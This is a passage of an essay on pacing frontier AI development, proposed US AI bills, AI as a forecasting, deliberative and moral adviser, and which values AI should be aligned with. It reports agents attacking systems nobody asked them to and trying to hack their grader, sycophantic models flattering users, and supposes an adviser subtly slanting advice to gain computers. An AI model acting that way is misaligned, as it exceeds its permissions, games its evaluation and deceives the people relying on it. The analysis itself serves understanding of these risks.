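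Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for an actual slowdown. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet.

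Amodei saw little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because models then could not deceive people or carry out plans to any significant degree. Studying them to learn about the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks one or two extra years of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) followed this with an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside each company, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and broader measures to pace the most advanced AI. He still rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that under his plan a company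 would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. On the same day, the heads of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Anthropic has meanwhile promised to wait 14 days before using each new model of its own to develop the next, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

A fixed wait between generations of models slows development most when progress is fastest. If a model takes 90 days to build its successor, a 90-day wait doubles the time between generations. If later models take only 10 days, the same wait stretches each generation to 100 days, ten times as long. A 14-day wait would lengthen the slow cycle by only 16%, from 90 days to 104, and the fast one from 10 days to 24. These figures exaggerate the effect, because human researchers and older models would keep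 working during the wait.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that large companies can absorb fixed costs that would cripple smaller ones. A $5 million annual audit would take 0.05% of revenue at a company that earned $10 billion a year, and half at one that earned $10 million. A law can exempt small companies, but it is harder to decide what to do about small models, which VandeHei and Allen note can also be dangerous, especially when anyone can download and alter them.

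Other critics fear that the companies will get rules that are too weak. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that an unregulated race is dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, since Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged the Senate to have the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. A month later, a draft bill leaked that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than a bill already before Congress and thought it might even make the release of a dangerous model harder to stop. Amodei's November outline is more demanding, but the leaked draft is a reason to compare what the company asks for in public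 with the text it gives to legislators.

Congress had passed none of this by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main approach | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations check models | No binding federal safety standards |
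| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | No direct limits on the pace of development |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside companies, and the regulator can limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures start only after 18 months |

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican supporter. California senator Josh Becker introduced a more direct proposal, SB 27, a few days later. It would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers can spend on AI research, and make them wait before using a new model for that research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they list serious weaknesses. The bill leaves the cap and the length of the wait blank. It also exempts models trained with fewer than 10^25 arithmetic operations, so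 companies could do their research with smaller models, which are improving quickly.

Timing may be a bigger problem than the wording. Lifland and colleagues put their median forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028. Their forecasts may well be too early, but an 18-month delay is a clear case of rules arriving more slowly than the technology they govern.

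People who expect moral convergence have a reason to dislike pacing, because it would postpone the arrival of machines with better judgement than ours. People who accept the practical version of the orthogonality thesis think engineers need the extra time to correct a machine's goals, since greater capability will not do it for them. Part of the case for pacing does not depend on this dispute, because even a perfectly obedient model could help a terrorist, and society would still need time to prepare.

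### Machines as advisers

A slowdown gives people more time to make decisions without making them better at it. AI might help people make better decisions, and researchers have tested several ways it could do this.

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schönegger and colleagues let 991 people consult AI assistants while answering forecasting questions. The assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. One assistant helped even though it was instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened in the past. The well-designed assistant did clearly better than this one only when the researchers left out one unusual question. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from talking the questions through with an assistant.

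AI has also helped people to agree. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Small groups in Britain gave their opinions on political questions, and the system drafted a statement for each group and revised it in response to the group's criticisms. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. Part of the wisdom gap is a lack of this kind of coordination, although a group can also agree on something unjust.

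Moral advice is harder to test, because there is no agreed list of right answers. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) had Americans compare GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of the philosopher who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. On average they rated the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. Those ratings show that the advice was persuasive, not that it was correct. In a 2023 experiment by Sebastian Krügel and colleagues, ChatGPT gave contradictory advice on trolley problems. Participants' judgements shifted towards whichever advice they read, though most participants thought they would have made the same judgement without it.

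People may also prefer advisers that make them less wise. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. After discussing a personal conflict with a flattering model, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. Yet they trusted that model more and were keener to use it again. A company training its adviser to maximise customer satisfaction would therefore have a reason to make it flatter people.

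Some researchers want to build wisdom into AI itself. In *Imagining and Building Wise Machines* (2024), Samuel Johnson and colleagues recommend teaching AI the kind of wise reasoning that Grossmann, a co-author, studies in people. They think this would make AI safer and more cooperative. It would probably reduce honest mistakes, but such reasoning is mostly a skill, and an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would benefit from it too.

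A more ambitious idea is to automate philosophy, since a machine might settle moral questions that people have failed to resolve for centuries. Training by reward works best when a grader can check the answer, as with a computer program or a proof. The computer scientist Wei Dai has pointed out that nobody has a good account of what makes philosophical reasoning correct, so it is unclear how to train a machine to do it well. If AI speeds up engineering much more than moral philosophy, it could widen the wisdom gap even while making people somewhat wiser.

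If the orthogonality thesis is true, none of these abilities guarantees that an adviser wants to help. A 2026 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, shows how easily the same skill can serve opposite ends. The researchers had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with GPT-4o, which they instructed to argue either for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model was as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. Encouragingly, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told it to use only accurate information, though it did not do so without being told.

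Engineers would therefore have to secure an adviser's motives separately from its ability, and a good record would not be enough. An adviser whose goal was to get more computers to run on could answer ninety-nine of a government's questions accurately and slightly slant its answer to the hundredth, about whether to build a data centre. Checking forecasts against events would catch ordinary errors but could easily miss this slant. Asking several models would help only if they did not share the bias, and large models' preferences tend to be alike.

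Moral convergence would make the outlook much better. The goals of a somewhat badly designed adviser would improve as it became more capable, and it might notice moral mistakes that its makers had missed. But people would benefit only if they let it disagree with them and could distinguish a machine that had discovered an unwelcome moral truth from one that was rationalizing its existing goals. This would be hard because either machine would be cleverer than the people it advised and would tell them they were wrong.

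### Serving an unwise society

If engineers solved the problem of motives, they could build a superintelligence that faithfully does what people want. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) doubt that this would be a success. They write that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences "could just as easily cause catastrophe as prevent it".

If the sugar planters of the British Caribbean had owned such a machine in 1750, it would have improved the crop, predicted slave revolts and written clever replies to abolitionists. Slavery there ended partly because enslaved people rebelled and campaigners slowly changed public opinion. The machine would have worked against both, even without any bad goals of its own. People today may be making equally serious mistakes, for example in how they treat animals.

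Evolutionary debunking arguments give one reason to suspect such mistakes. Dale and Saad illustrate them with a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. If you learned that someone had given you this pill, you would no longer have good grounds for the belief, even though it might be true. According to these arguments, natural selection is like the pill because it gave people values that helped them reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

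The most ambitious version of the argument would undermine all our values at once, along with any judgement about what to replace them with, so nobody could say what an AI should be aligned with. Dale and Saad do not endorse it, and think there may be good reason to reject an argument that would overturn so many beliefs. Narrower versions, aimed at values such as selfishness or the desire for retribution, are more plausible and leave people with other values to rely on.

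Dale and Saad describe several things engineers could align an AI with instead of people's present wishes. The planters' machine shows a problem with each.

- What people would want if they were fully informed and reasoned consistently. This might have changed the minds of planters who held false beliefs about Africans. It would not have changed a planter who knew the facts and did not care.
- The result of a fair procedure, such as a referendum. In 1750 very few British people could vote, and no enslaved person could, so somebody would first have had to decide what was fair.
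- A moral principle, such as benefiting all sentient beings. This would have worked well, but the planters would not have chosen it.
- Whatever the true moral theory recommends. This could have corrected the planters without their having to know the answer, but engineers would have to express it in a form that a machine could follow, and the machine would have to be able to find the truth.

Following people's fully informed wishes produces good results only if knowledge and consistency improve people's goals, which is a mild form of moral convergence. If Hume was right that reason alone cannot correct a desire, a perfectly informed society could still want something terrible.

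The best choice may also depend on what the machine is for. Dale and Saad see nothing wrong with a personal assistant that follows one person's preferences, if it can significantly affect only that person. A system that could shape the whole future should not depend on anyone's whims. For such a system they favour a moral parliament, in which different moral views are represented and no single view dictates the outcome.

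Suppose people are 60% confident in a morality that counts only humans and 40% confident in one that also counts animals. A machine that always followed the likelier view would ignore animals. In a parliament with seats in those proportions, the humans-only party might care a great deal about hospitals and very little about how farmers keep chickens, so it could offer better conditions for chickens in return for support on hospitals. An unpopular moral view would then have some influence before most people accepted it. But people would still have to decide which views got seats, and in 1750 they might have given abolitionists hardly any.

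A machine must be able to revise its values to correct any errors people put into them, but it may then abandon good values too. Dale and Saad warn that an AI might change its values in response to a debunking argument, whether or not the argument was sound, and that such a system would probably be vulnerable to other kinds of failure. Engineers would need to build a machine that responds to good moral arguments and resists bad ones, which is difficult even for people.

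In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that once humanity is safe from extinction, it should spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best, and avoid irreversible steps while it does so. He calls this the Long Reflection. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that only something like a powerful world government could hold everyone back for so long, and that such a government might never let the period end. If its rulers had a faithful superintelligence, the errors of their time could last as long as their rule.
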